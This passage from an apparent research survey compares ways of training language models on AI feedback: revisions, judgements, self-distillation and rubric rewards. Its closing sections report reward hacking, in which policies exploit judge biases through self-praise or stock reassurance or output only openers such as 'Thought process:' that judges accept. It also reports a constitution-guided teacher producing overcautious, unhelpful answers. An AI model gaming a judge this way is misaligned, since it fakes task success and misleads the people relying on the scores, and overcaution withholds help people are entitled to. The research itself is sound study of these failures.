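One likely reason is that a revision keeps much of the original. SFT trains the policy to reproduce the copied sentences as much as the corrected ones. Under a contrastive loss, the shared text appears on both sides and its effects partly cancel, so more of the update concerns the correction. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues explain the success of revision pairs this way and cite their control dataset as evidence. GPT-4-turbo also supplied the better answer in that dataset, but its answer differed from Llama's in many irrelevant ways, and training on it with APO-zero made the policy far worse.

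This explanation works less well for the difference between revisions and judgements, because judged pairs were almost as closely matched as revision pairs. On average, the two answers shared 43% of their distinct tokens in a revision pair, 39% in a judged pair and 24% in the control. But the better answer in a judged pair was only slightly better than Llama's average, while a revision could be much better. Some of the advantage of revisions under APO-zero probably comes from GPT-4-turbo's strength.

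### How far to trust the result

SFT on revisions may have scored low because the model partly lost the ability to end its answers. When the researchers tested the two best checkpoints from that run on AlpacaEval, the answers had grown by an average of 6,108 characters, compared with 156 for SFT on judged answers. The revisions were not that much longer than the originals, because the researchers had filtered out large changes in length. If the model did partly lose this ability, the score of 0.92 understates what a model can learn by imitating revisions.

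In the 2024 preprint, the SFT results on the June 2024 version of MixEval-Hard are identical for judged answers and revisions, with an average change of −0.91 and a best checkpoint at +0.65. The 2025 journal version by D'Oosterlinck and colleagues keeps those figures for judged answers but gives −1.63 and +0.95 for revisions, so the preprint's revision row was probably a copying error. The August figures are the same in both versions. With the corrected figures, the June and August tests show the same main pattern. In June, judged answers again did better on average under SFT, though the average change was negative for both, and revisions again did better under APO-zero (2.93 points, compared with 0.02).

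The paper's best-known result is a gain of 7.65 points on the June test. It comes from the best of 18 checkpoints, chosen by its score on that same test. More than half the gain came from trivia questions, where accuracy rose from 34.3% to 49.2%. Accuracy on MMLU questions fell from 43.7% to 39.0%.

Results in an appendix to the preprint narrow the gap further. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues split the pairs into single answers labelled good or bad and trained on them with a version of APO-zero made for such data. On the August test, judged answers then gained 3.92 points and revisions gained 1.13. With the best objective for each dataset, revisions lead by 4.39 points to 3.92. On the June test the lead was larger, 2.93 to 1.60. The standard deviation across checkpoints is about a point for each run, and the researchers don't report repeated runs with different random seeds.

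On AlpacaEval, judged pairs did better than revision pairs under four of the five objectives, and the largest gain was 7.63 points with judged pairs and 5.08 with revision pairs. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues ran this test only on the two checkpoints from each run that had done best on MixEval-Hard. They give more weight to MixEval-Hard because its questions have known answers, while AlpacaEval relies on a model's preferences. They also doubt that AlpacaEval's correction for length works when a model's answers are always longer than the baseline's. Both points are reasonable, but a constitution mostly covers qualities that can't be checked against known answers, so AlpacaEval may be the more relevant test here.

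The experiment also differs from both published methods. The researchers made all the pairs before training began, so the policy never received feedback on its newer answers. Their judge chose between answers instead of scoring them, so the experiment tests judgements in general, not direct RLAIF. They asked for clarity, correctness and engagement, and didn't measure harmlessness. GPT-4-turbo was much stronger than Llama, so its revisions could also teach Llama things it didn't know. As a judge, it could only pick the better of two answers Llama had written. The researchers didn't include a run with Llama as its own judge and reviser, which would have removed this advantage of revision.

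### Copying a teacher as strong as the judge

If a stronger model is available, a developer can train on its answers to the prompts, with no judgements or revisions. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) found that this simple method worked as well as AI feedback or better.

They suspected that earlier studies had overstated the benefit of AI feedback. A typical pipeline of the time fine-tuned a model on answers from GPT-3.5 and then trained it further on preferences from GPT-4. The second stage used data from a better model as well as a different kind of training, and either could have caused the improvement.

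To separate the two, they used about 46,000 single-turn prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and several pretrained models, including versions of Llama, Mistral, Mixtral, Yi and DeepSeek. For the AI-feedback pipeline, they fine-tuned each model on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts. For the remaining 90%, GPT-4 or Claude chose between GPT-3.5's answer and the fine-tuned model's, and they then trained the model on those choices with DPO. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same pretrained models on GPT-4's or Claude's answers to all the prompts.

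AI feedback improved on SFT with GPT-3.5's answers, often by more than 10 percentage points on AlpacaEval. But SFT on the stronger model's answers matched or beat the full pipeline for every pretrained model. When the pipeline's SFT stage also used the stronger model's answers, the preference stage added little or nothing. The test favoured AI feedback, since the model that supplied the preferences also judged the final answers, using the same prompt.

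They repeated part of the experiment on Mistral 7B with reward-model RLAIF. Starting from SFT on GPT-3.5's answers, reinforcement learning with PPO added at most 3.4 points and DPO added 14.4. SFT on GPT-4's answers added roughly 20. They suspect that PPO did badly because of their limited computing budget, and they updated only a small set of added weights in that run. The PPO result is therefore weak evidence of how well direct RLAIF would work with more compute.

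They use a toy problem to show why imitation might win. The problem has 100 possible answers, ranked by quality. The teacher's answers cluster around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. A policy that copies 500,000 of the teacher's answers earns a higher average reward than one that learns from preferences over 500,000 pairs of the student's answers, because the student's pairs contain almost nothing as good as the teacher's typical answer.

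The pretrained model mattered too. Llama 7B had a 45.0% win rate when trained on preferences about its own answers and 47.6% when trained on preferences about Mistral 7B's. Mistral 7B had a 71.1% win rate with its own data and 68.5% with Llama's. Swapping the data changed each model's win rate by 2.6 points, while the two models differed by 23.5 points when trained on the same data.

### Why equal strength is a different case

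These results are a good reason to copy a stronger model when one is available. They don't show what to do when the judge is no stronger than the policy, as when a developer trains a frontier model. In the toy problem, a student would gain nothing by imitating a teacher at its own level. Preferences could still help, because a model's answers vary and some are better than others. Direct RLAIF can improve a policy even without a stronger judge, as it did for Lee and colleagues' dialogue policy.

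Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested this case more directly in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on its own answers to 50,000 prompts. Training it to imitate those answers lowered its average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 62.7, while training it with DPO to prefer them to a smaller Llama model's answers raised the average to 64.3. DPO with the preferences reversed lowered it to 63.2. The gain is small, but none of the training answers were better than the model could already write.

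Training on the contrast between two answers helped even when both were worse than the model's own. Geng and colleagues removed all the answers by strong models from UltraFeedback and trained the same Llama on the rest. SFT on the better answer in each pair cut its average score from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 64.5.

A simpler experiment with a 3-billion-parameter Llama illustrates the mechanism. The model initially used an average of 5.9 bold headings per answer. After SFT on answers with three headings, it used 4.4. After DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings beat one with two, it used 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. Imitating an answer moves the model towards it, whereas training on a contrast between two answers moves the model in the direction of their difference and can take it far past both. This is useful if the difference is a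 real improvement, but harmful if it reflects a consistent quirk of the judge or reviser.

Sharma and colleagues didn't test training on revisions, which is another option for a developer when the teacher model is only as strong as the model being trained. Training a model on its own first answers teaches it nothing new, but its revisions may be better than those answers. This depends on conditions such as having many bad answers to repair.

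### Does the worse answer add anything?

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated either experiment with a judge and reviser as strong as the policy. Two studies tested the explanations for the experiments' results, and their findings seem to conflict.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, concluded that the quality of the better answer in each pair matters most and that the gap in quality between the two answers matters little. They trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT and used a reward model to sort answers by quality. Improving the better answers while keeping the gap about the same raised AlpacaEval scores by 7.1 to 8.7 points. Keeping the better answers fixed and widening the gap with worse alternatives raised scores by only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

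They also compared SFT on the best answers with a form of DPO that paired those answers with new ones from the current policy. SFT raised the score from 12.7 to 35.8, and DPO raised it to 37.6. On a smaller dataset, SFT scored 18.7 and DPO scored 19.0.

There is a mathematical reason for this similarity. At the start of training, $u_w$ and $u_l$ are both zero, so DPO's average update follows

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]\Big).$$

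If the worse answers are samples from the current policy, the last term is zero:

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

This leaves the SFT update, scaled by $\beta/2$. Pan and colleagues show that, for small $\beta$, the main correction later in training is a KL penalty. A developer who replaces SFT with DPO in this setting gains little beyond that penalty.

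The argument applies only in part to the revision pairs that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues used. The worse answers came from the policy before training, and the researchers reused them for 18 epochs. As the policy changed, those answers resembled its current ones less, so the term would cancel less. Pan and colleagues also assume in their derivation that the two answers in a pair are independent, but a revision is built from the answer it replaces.

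Geng and colleagues started from the same Tülu model and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They built 21 datasets by pairing answers from Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes and treating the larger model's answer as the better one. The quality gap between the paired answers strongly predicted how much the policy improved, up to a gap of about 0.55 on a 5-point scale. Widening it further made little difference. Once the better answers were as good as the policy's own, improving them further hardly helped. Training the policy to prefer answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen over those from a 1.5-billion-parameter one raised its average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, a larger gain than they got from SFT on a 72-billion-parameter Qwen's answers.

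Tülu-3-8B-SFT had already been trained on answers from strong models, including GPT-4o, yet it still improved when trained on preference pairs. This is evidence against a broad reading of Sharma and colleagues, on which feedback adds nothing once the SFT data is good. But as Geng and colleagues acknowledge, the earlier training also limits the comparison with SFT, because the model may have had less left to learn from further imitation.

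The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Pan and colleagues agree that a model learns nothing from a pair with almost no contrast, and the gaps they tested may all have been larger than the one at which Geng and colleagues saw the benefit level off. The studies also measured results differently. Pan and colleagues' evidence comes mainly from AlpacaEval, and scores on their other benchmarks changed much less, whereas Geng and colleagues averaged over tests that mostly have right answers.

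These studies suggest that imitation works when the target is clearly better than what the policy writes, and that training on the contrast between a better and a worse answer can work even when the better one isn't. Bai and colleagues' revisions were clearly better than the policy's own answers on harmlessness. A current model revising its own mostly acceptable answers would improve them only a little. In that case, training it to prefer the revision to the original looks more promising than SFT on the revision alone, although none of these studies tried it. The poor result for SFT on GPT-4-turbo's revisions doesn't fit this account well, unless the overlong answers explain it.

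### Choices are not scores

Most of this evidence concerns judges that choose between answers, and it may not apply to judges that score them one at a time. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found that separate ratings of two answers disagreed with a direct ranking of them in 60% of comparisons, for both human and AI annotators.

*Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) measured how consistent judge models are when they compare answers directly and when they score them separately. Two judge models assessed six candidate answers to each of 300 situations. For the traits that the researchers wanted to train, the judges' verdicts on which candidates were better correlated at 0.71 with direct comparisons and at 0.36 with separate scores. The researchers estimated that reaching a correlation of 0.8 would take about seven scores per candidate, but fewer than two comparisons.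 Separate scores of overall quality were more consistent than separate scores of the traits, with a correlation of 0.59.

A single score could thus be a noisier signal than the choices in D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' experiment. Direct RLAIF scores a very large number of fresh answers, which helps offset this noise. Nobody has measured how these two effects together compare with the effect of using revisions.

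The table shows which combinations researchers have tried. Only D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested two kinds of feedback under both imitation and contrast with the same policy and prompts.

| Feedback | Imitating the better answer | Contrast on pairs made before training | Reinforcement learning on fresh answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for single answers | He and colleagues; Li and colleagues | Geng and colleagues, using the original Tülu 3 data | Lee and colleagues (direct RLAIF); Gunjal and colleagues |
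| Choices between answers | D'Oosterlinck and colleagues | D'Oosterlinck and colleagues; Sharma and colleagues | Bai and colleagues (RL-CAI); Sharma and colleagues, both through a reward model |
| Revisions | Bai and colleagues (SL-CAI); D'Oosterlinck and colleagues | D'Oosterlinck and colleagues | Only with a separate reward, as in Song and colleagues |

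## Methods that learn from critiques of the model's own answers

A judge score doesn't show what was wrong with an answer, and fine-tuning on a rewrite also trains the model on the parts that needed no correction. In 2026, several research groups argued that developers can avoid both limitations. In their methods, the policy answers a prompt and receives a written critique, and training then moves it towards what it would have written if it had been given the critique from the start.

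These methods are forms of self-distillation. Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the predictions of another, the teacher. In self-distillation, both are the same model with different prompts, and here only the teacher's prompt contains the critique.

### How a critique becomes a training signal

The best-known version is Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026). The policy first writes an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. A critic, a user or a program then supplies feedback $f$, which could be a critique or an error message. With $f$ added to the prompt, the same model reads through $y$ again and computes the probability of every possible next token at each position. It doesn't write a new answer. The update then moves the policy's probabilities without the feedback towards the teacher's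 probabilities with it, by reducing the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SDPO}}(\theta) = \sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \bar{\pi}_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big).$$

The bar means the update treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed. Otherwise, the model could reduce the loss by learning to ignore the feedback.

This is mathematically a form of reinforcement learning in which every token has its own advantage:

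$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

The advantage is positive for tokens that the feedback makes more likely and negative for those it makes less likely.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks Qwen3-8B for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model writes `range(1, n + 1)`, which includes n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." The probabilities in this table are invented to show how the method works.

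| Token | Probability without feedback | Probability with feedback | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| `return`, earlier in the answer | 0.99 | 0.98 | −0.01 |
| `+`, after the n | 0.90 | 0.05 | −2.89 |
| `)`, in place of the `+` | 0.08 | 0.93 | 2.45 |

The signal on the plus sign is almost 300 times as strong as the signal on `return`. The last row shows a token that the policy never wrote. SDPO compares the probabilities of many possible tokens at each position, so the update also makes that correction more likely.

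GRPO would give every token in this answer the same advantage. If half the answers in the group passed, that advantage would be −1, so `return` would be penalized as much as the plus sign. GRPO can isolate the plus sign as the mistake only by comparing many answers with and without it. Working out which part of an answer led to its reward is called the credit-assignment problem. Direct RLAIF has the same problem when it uses GRPO, since a low judge score for the wifi answer would penalize a polite opening as much as the hacking app.

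Like direct RLAIF, and unlike revise-then-train, SDPO trains on the policy's own current answers and gets new feedback on each one. Like revise-then-train, it needs no scalar reward. But it concentrates on the tokens that the feedback affects, while SL-CAI learns equally from every token of a revision.

The training signal depends on how the critic writes the feedback. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, trained a small Qwen model on maths problems with two kinds of feedback: a complete reference solution, and a critique that copied the model's correct steps word for word and rewrote the wrong ones. The critique produced sharply negative advantages around the error and positive ones on the correct steps before it. The reference solution produced negative advantages almost everywhere, even for a fully correct answer, because it worded the same steps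 differently. A critique that said a step was correct without copying it had a similar effect to the reference solution. Critiques in Constitutional AI describe faults without repeating the rest of the answer, so they might also give a less precise signal.

The model trained on the step-by-step critiques solved 35.8% of the test problems on average, versus 30.6% with reference solutions and 19.7% with GRPO. But the test had only 30 problems, and the researchers used those same problems to pick each method's best checkpoint. The critic was also a much larger model that had the reference solution in its prompt.

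### SDPO compared with GRPO

Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on 131 competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The feedback was error messages and failed tests, plus a correct solution if the policy had found one in the same group of attempts. Qwen3-8B started at 27.9% accuracy and reached 41.2% with GRPO and 48.8% with SDPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy after generating a quarter as many answers. When the researchers averaged SDPO's advantages into one number per answer, SDPO lost part of its lead but still beat GRPO. Both the feedback's content and the token-level signal therefore seemed to help.

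They also fine-tuned the model on correct answers it had written with feedback in its prompt. This method, which is close to revise-then-train with a filter for correctness, reached 42.7%.

However, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, showed that the coding experiment was seriously flawed because the original researchers had trained and tested on the same problems, holding back only half of each problem's test cases. Adhinarta and colleagues divided the problems into separate training and test sets and ran both methods for 200 steps with four random seeds. On new problems, GRPO improved Qwen3-8B by 3.7 percentage points, while SDPO made it 2.5 points worse. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct gained 2.6 points with GRPO and lost 9.9 with SDPO.

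SDPO had mostly learned to solve its training problems. Even on those problems, GRPO overtook it with both Qwen models after about 160 steps, twice as many as in the original comparison. The 42.7% for fine-tuning came from the same flawed test, so it is weak evidence about whether SDPO beats training on corrected answers.

The original results on science questions and tool use are more reliable because the test questions were separate. In those experiments, SDPO used a correct answer from the same group in place of written feedback. SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%, and SDPO's answers were less than a third as long. In the 2026 reproduction with Qwen3-8B, SDPO did better than GRPO in chemistry (77.7% vs. 68.9%), about as well in the other three sciences, and worse on tool use (53.5% vs. 66.3%).

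SDPO also damaged skills outside the training subject. After training on one science, the model's average accuracy on the other subjects and tool use fell by 7 to 17 points, whereas with GRPO it rose by about a point.

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, offer an explanation for similar losses in maths. A teacher model expresses little doubt when its prompt contains the solution. In their tests, adding the solution cut the average answer from about 13,000 tokens to 1,900, and words such as "wait" and "maybe" from 182 per answer to 9. A student that copies this confident style stops checking its work, even though it doesn't have the solution. SDPO lowered one reasoning model's score on a set of competition maths problems by about 40%, while GRPO raised it slightly.

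The same problem can affect training on rewritten answers. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned that model on 800 correct answers written with the solution in view, its score fell from 54.8% to 20.2%. Fine-tuning on correct answers written without the solution lowered it only to 51.0%. A critique usually reveals less than a full solution, so it should do less harm. In their SDPO runs, performance did fall less when the teacher was given a shortened solution.

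### Training on a second attempt

Song and colleagues study what they call reinforcement learning from text feedback, in which the policy writes a second attempt after receiving a critique. Their self-distillation variant then trains the policy to give good second attempts in response to the original prompt, without the critique. This resembles revise-then-train more than SDPO does, because the policy learns from revised text. Unlike revise-then-train, the method has the policy keep producing new revisions during training, and it needs a score as well as a critique.

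Song and colleagues found problems with several simple versions. One computes each second attempt's advantage relative to the other second attempts in its group, as GRPO would. If critiques make 95% of second attempts correct, all eight in a group will be correct about 66% of the time. The policy learns nothing from such a group, even if most of the first attempts were wrong. They instead subtract the first attempts' average reward from each second attempt's reward. If 20% of the first attempts were correct, each correct second attempt gets a weight of 0.8.

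Another problem comes from correcting for off-policy data. The policy wrote the second attempt with a critique in its prompt but has to learn to write it without one. The standard correction multiplies the attempt's weight by

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})},$$

where $f$ stands for the first attempt and its critique. If each of 500 tokens is 2% less likely without the critique, the product is about 0.00004 and the attempt hardly counts. If each is 2% more likely, the product is about 20,000. Training was more stable and worked better without the correction, even though the update then no longer follows the expected reward exactly.

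Ordinary reinforcement learning over both attempts taught the policy to use critiques, but in most tests the policy's first attempts were no better than with ordinary GRPO.

The final method, self-distillation, beat GRPO by much more on logic puzzles than on maths problems. On Knights and Knaves, a logic puzzle about who is lying, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 5.8% before training, 37.3% after GRPO and 80.2% after self-distillation. On MATH500, a set of maths problems, GRPO reached 52.6% and self-distillation 54.8%. Replacing the critique with a statement of whether the answer was correct made the method much less effective, so the content of the critiques mattered. However, the critic was a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, almost 30 times as many as the policy, so the critiques could also pass on knowledge that the policy lacked.

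The method's score of 8.80 for stories on LitBench looks less impressive given its result on WritingBench, which covers more kinds of writing. Song and colleagues found that the same trained model scored only 6.71 there, up from 5.71 before training, while GRPO reached 5.92. A method that uses feedback to improve text without training the model scored 8.25 on LitBench but 5.30 on WritingBench, below the original model. A method can apparently score high on LitBench without improving writing much in general.

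### Training the teacher to use critiques

SDPO relies on the model's existing ability to use feedback. In *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026), Li, Nijkamp and colleagues report that SDPO's teacher gets worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones as training goes on. Their method, Variational Policy Distillation (VPD), trains the teacher too. With feedback in its prompt, the teacher learns to raise the probability of answers that passed a check and lower that of answers that failed. The student then learns from the teacher as in SDPO. The teacher and student share the same weights, with one teacher update for every five student updates.

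On LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-8B reached 49.6% with VPD, 47.3% with SDPO and 45.6% with GRPO. These experiments copied the original SDPO test setup, so they probably have the same flaw. On science questions, the averages were 77.2% with VPD, 74.4% with SDPO and 73.1% with GRPO.

In the experiment most relevant to Constitutional AI, the model wrote critiques of its own failed answers. With these critiques as feedback, VPD averaged 78.1% on the science questions and SDPO averaged 74.9%, at least as good as when the feedback was a correct answer. Useful critiques therefore don't have to come from a stronger model. But VPD still relied on a check of which answers were correct, and no such check exists for most principles in a constitution.

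VPD doesn't overcome SDPO's main limits. SDPO's performance collapsed on hard maths problems and with base models without instruction training. VPD delayed the collapse, but GRPO finished ahead in both cases. VPD also requires pass-or-fail results, so it loses one of SDPO's advantages over direct RLAIF.

### Open-ended answers and written principles

Few tests cover tasks whose answers can't be checked reliably. In one, *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) applied SDPO to 14,000 real conversations, using the user's next message as the critique. In one illustration, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer, gets "YES, water is wet" and replies "I said YES or NO only." The advantages then penalize the extra words. When the next message changes the subject instead, the advantages are close to zero.

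Training on these conversations raised Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval from 49.3% to 51.9% and its score on creative-writing prompts from 13.7 to 16.2. The gains are modest, but the method needed no judge, reward or rewritten answers. The researchers didn't compare it with direct RLAIF or training on revisions. The conversations also contained answers from older OpenAI models, so the training data was off-policy.

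*Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (Bablani, Gupta and Chen, 2026) provides the most direct comparison, using the same physician-written HealthBench rubrics in three ways. For GRPO, GPT-4.1 scored answers against the rubric. For self-distillation, the teacher's prompt included the rubric. For SFT, the model answered with the rubric in its prompt, then trained on those answers with the rubric removed from the prompt. The table shows HealthBench scores, with a range for the four versions of self-distillation.

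| Model | Before training | SFT on rubric-guided answers | GRPO on rubric scores | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.9% | 16.9% | 19.3% | 20.3–21.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 26.9% | 22.6% | 26.8% | 32.4–34.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.1% | 17.6% | 11.6% | 19.6–21.3% |

Self-distillation did best with every model, while GRPO beat SFT with the Qwen models but did worse than SFT with Llama. Self-distillation's success depended on training on the policy's own answers. When Qwen2.5-7B trained on the teacher's answers instead, its best score with a rubric fell from 21.5% to 15.4%, below the untrained model's score.

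However, the GRPO baseline may be unusually weak, because GRPO with rubric rewards clearly beat SFT on the same benchmark in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments. Bablani and colleagues also trained each configuration only once. A rubric differs from a critique in that it lists what a good answer should contain and stays the same whatever the policy writes. The SFT data consisted of first answers, not revisions, so the comparison doesn't include revise-then-train.

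Tests with written principles show a similar gap. In *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) put a safety constitution in the teacher's prompt and trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that handles images and text, as the student. On one safety benchmark, the trained model had a win rate over the original of 64.5% for safety but only 25.0% for helpfulness. GRPO with a reward model scored 63.8% for safety and 50.7% for helpfulness. The constitution had made the teacher's answers short and overcautious, and the student copied that style.

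Wen and colleagues fixed this by fine-tuning the teacher first. They trained it on a mix of the original model's answers to ordinary requests and safe answers, which stronger models wrote under the constitution and the original model then rewrote. After self-distillation from this teacher, the student's win rates were 77.8% for safety and 81.3% for helpfulness. With another model, InternVL-3.5-8B, the method scored 6 points higher than GRPO on safety and about the same on helpfulness. Like Constitutional AI, the successful version began with supervised training on rewritten answers, but it applied this training to the teacher.

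*PolicyAlign* (2026) and *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) also give the teacher written rules but no critique of the particular answer. No study appears to have trained a policy on token-level signals from constitutional critiques and compared the result with SL-CAI or direct RLAIF. Critiques might help little beyond what the constitution already provides, since they barely improved large models' revisions in Bai and colleagues' experiments.

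## How each method goes wrong

Judges and revisers both make mistakes, and the policy learns from those mistakes too. Under direct RLAIF, the policy in effect searches for answers that the judge overrates, so a small flaw in the judge can dominate training. Under revise-then-train, the policy copies the flaws in the revised answers, usually at about the same rate. Researchers have studied flawed judges much more than flawed revisers, and most of the tested remedies are for judges.

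### The first signs

In 2022, Bai and colleagues found that when they trained RL-CAI for too long, it became harsh towards people who asked harmful questions, or added stock reassurance to most of its answers. In one example, a user asks whether white people are superior to other races. The model rejects the idea, then adds, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." A reward model trained to prefer kind and harmless answers probably gave such lines high scores whatever the question. Bai and colleagues rewrote some of the principles to discourage accusatory or overreactive answers. This seemed to help, though they judged the effect only by reading samples.

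Lee and colleagues found a more trivial example. Their RLHF and RLAIF policies often ended summaries with extra periods or spaces, which they thought might be reward hacking. The KL penalty evidently didn't prevent this. They deleted the extra characters before human raters saw the summaries, so the published win rates are for the edited summaries. They don't mention whether direct RLAIF had the same problem.

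### True quality, bias and noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, divide a judge's score for an answer into three parts:

$$J(x, y) = r^*(x, y) + B(y) + \varepsilon.$$

Here $r^*$ is the answer's true quality. The bias, $B$, is the total the judge adds or subtracts for features unrelated to quality, such as a flattering tone. The last term, $\varepsilon$, is random noise. Reward hacking occurs when the average bias in the policy's scores rises while average true quality stays flat or falls.

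Noise slows training but averages out over many scores, because it favours no particular kind of answer. Bias doesn't average out, because it always favours the same features. The policy's expected update therefore follows the gradient of $r^*$ plus the gradient of the bias $B$, and the score alone gives no way to separate the two.

Bias also matters more as training goes on. Early on, the policy's answers differ a lot in quality, and those differences determine most of the advantages. Once most answers are about equally good, bias may cause most of the remaining differences in score. GRPO can make this worse when it divides by the standard deviation of the scores. If four answers to a prompt are equally good and the judge gives one a bonus for a reassuring phrase, that answer's advantage is $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.7, whether the bonus is a tenth of a point or five points.

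The KL penalty limits the damage. For the objective that Lee and colleagues used, the best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{1-\beta}{\beta}\, J(x, y)\Big).$$

With $\beta = 0.05$, the optimal policy weights each answer's original probability by $e$ raised to 19 times its reward. One point on the judge's ten-point scale is worth 2/9 after a linear rescaling, so answers containing a phrase that earns an extra point become $e^{19 \times 2/9}$, or about 68, times as likely relative to equally good answers without it. A phrase that started in 1% of answers would end up in about 41%, although training usually stops before it reaches this optimum. The KL penalty limits a real one-point improvement just as much, so a developer who tightens it to suppress the phrase also holds back real improvements.

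An answer's true quality is normally hidden, so Wang and colleagues added a known bias to the scores used for training. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on scores from a 27-billion-parameter judge. A second judge added 0.5 to the score whenever an answer had a chosen feature: certain words, a certain format, a blessing, or praise for the answer itself. They tested each feature on HealthBench and on an instruction-following dataset.

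The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. On HealthBench, the model that learned to praise itself scored 36.1, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without the planted bias. On Arena-Hard, where another model compares answers in pairs, the scores of several hacked models barely fell. The researchers suspect that this evaluator also favors the features that earned the bonus, which is a reason to distrust tests that rely on a single judge.

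The policy began exploiting the bonus sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers. On HealthBench, blessings were about as common in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones, and the policy began exploiting them at step 68. The odds of self-praise were about half as high in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones, and the policy began exploiting it at step 460. This fits RL-CAI's reassurance, which would often appear alongside a harmless answer.

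### Weak judges and how to refresh them

Ye and Benton studied judges with no planted bias. On the strong judge's 100-point scale, training with a weak judge gained about 3 points for Qwen3-8B and 7 for Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 39 and 18 from a strong judge. The weak judge therefore produced 8% and 39% of the strong judge's gains. These figures overstate how well the weak judge worked, because they come from the best checkpoint before quality began to fall. The decline started within a few hundred steps, and they found it difficult to reverse.

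They give a simple condition for when a weak judge should help. If $R^*$ is the strong judge's score and $A_{\text{weak}}$ is the advantage computed from the weak judge's scores, a small update changes the average strong-judge score by approximately

$$\Delta \approx \eta\, \mathbb{E}\big[R^* A_{\text{weak}}\big],$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the update. This is positive as long as the answers that the weak judge scores above average also tend to be the better ones. For both policies, the two judges' scores were positively correlated at the start. The correlation then fell as the policy changed, and quality sometimes dropped even while it was still positive.

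The most successful remedy was retraining the weak judge on the strong judge's written assessments of the policy's latest answers. For Qwen3-8B, 3,000 assessments at the start and 1,500 more every 500 steps recovered about 80% of the available gain. With 20,000 at the start and 10,000 more every 800 steps, the policy recovered all of it. Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered all of the gain with 3,000 at the start and 1,500 more every 250 steps.

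The judge trained only to predict scores failed within 200 steps of each update, even though it had as much data as the most heavily trained of these judges for Qwen3-8B. A judge trained on the written feedback without the scores did as well as one trained on the same amount of data with both, so the feedback seems to contain what the judge needs. But the successful judges also wrote an assessment before scoring, while the scores-only judge produced a number directly, and that could explain part of the difference. Ye and Benton tested the scores-only judge with Qwen3-8B alone and ran each method only once or twice.

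Better instructions for the weak judge helped less. A rubric based on the strong judge's assessments raised the recovered gain for Qwen3-8B from 8% to 35%, and later revisions of the rubric added little. For Claude Haiku 4.5, rubrics did no better than the original prompt. Even with training on the strong judge's scores, the policy's answers eventually lost their variety, and the researchers had to choose a stopping point by hand.

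### Judges that accept empty answers

In the most extreme failures, the policy stops attempting the task. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on reasoning questions with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. The judge received a correct answer to each question and only had to check whether the policy's answer matched it. During training, the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and its KL divergence rose sharply. It had learned to write only an opening such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge marked as correct.

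The researchers then tested ten such strings on a range of judges. Qwen2.5-72B accepted "Thought process:" for 67% to 91% of questions, depending on the dataset. GPT-4o accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." for 54% of GSM8K questions. Larger judges weren't safer. Across all the tests, Qwen2.5-7B accepted these strings 13% of the time and the 72-billion-parameter version 67%, although the larger model agreed with human graders more often on ordinary answers.

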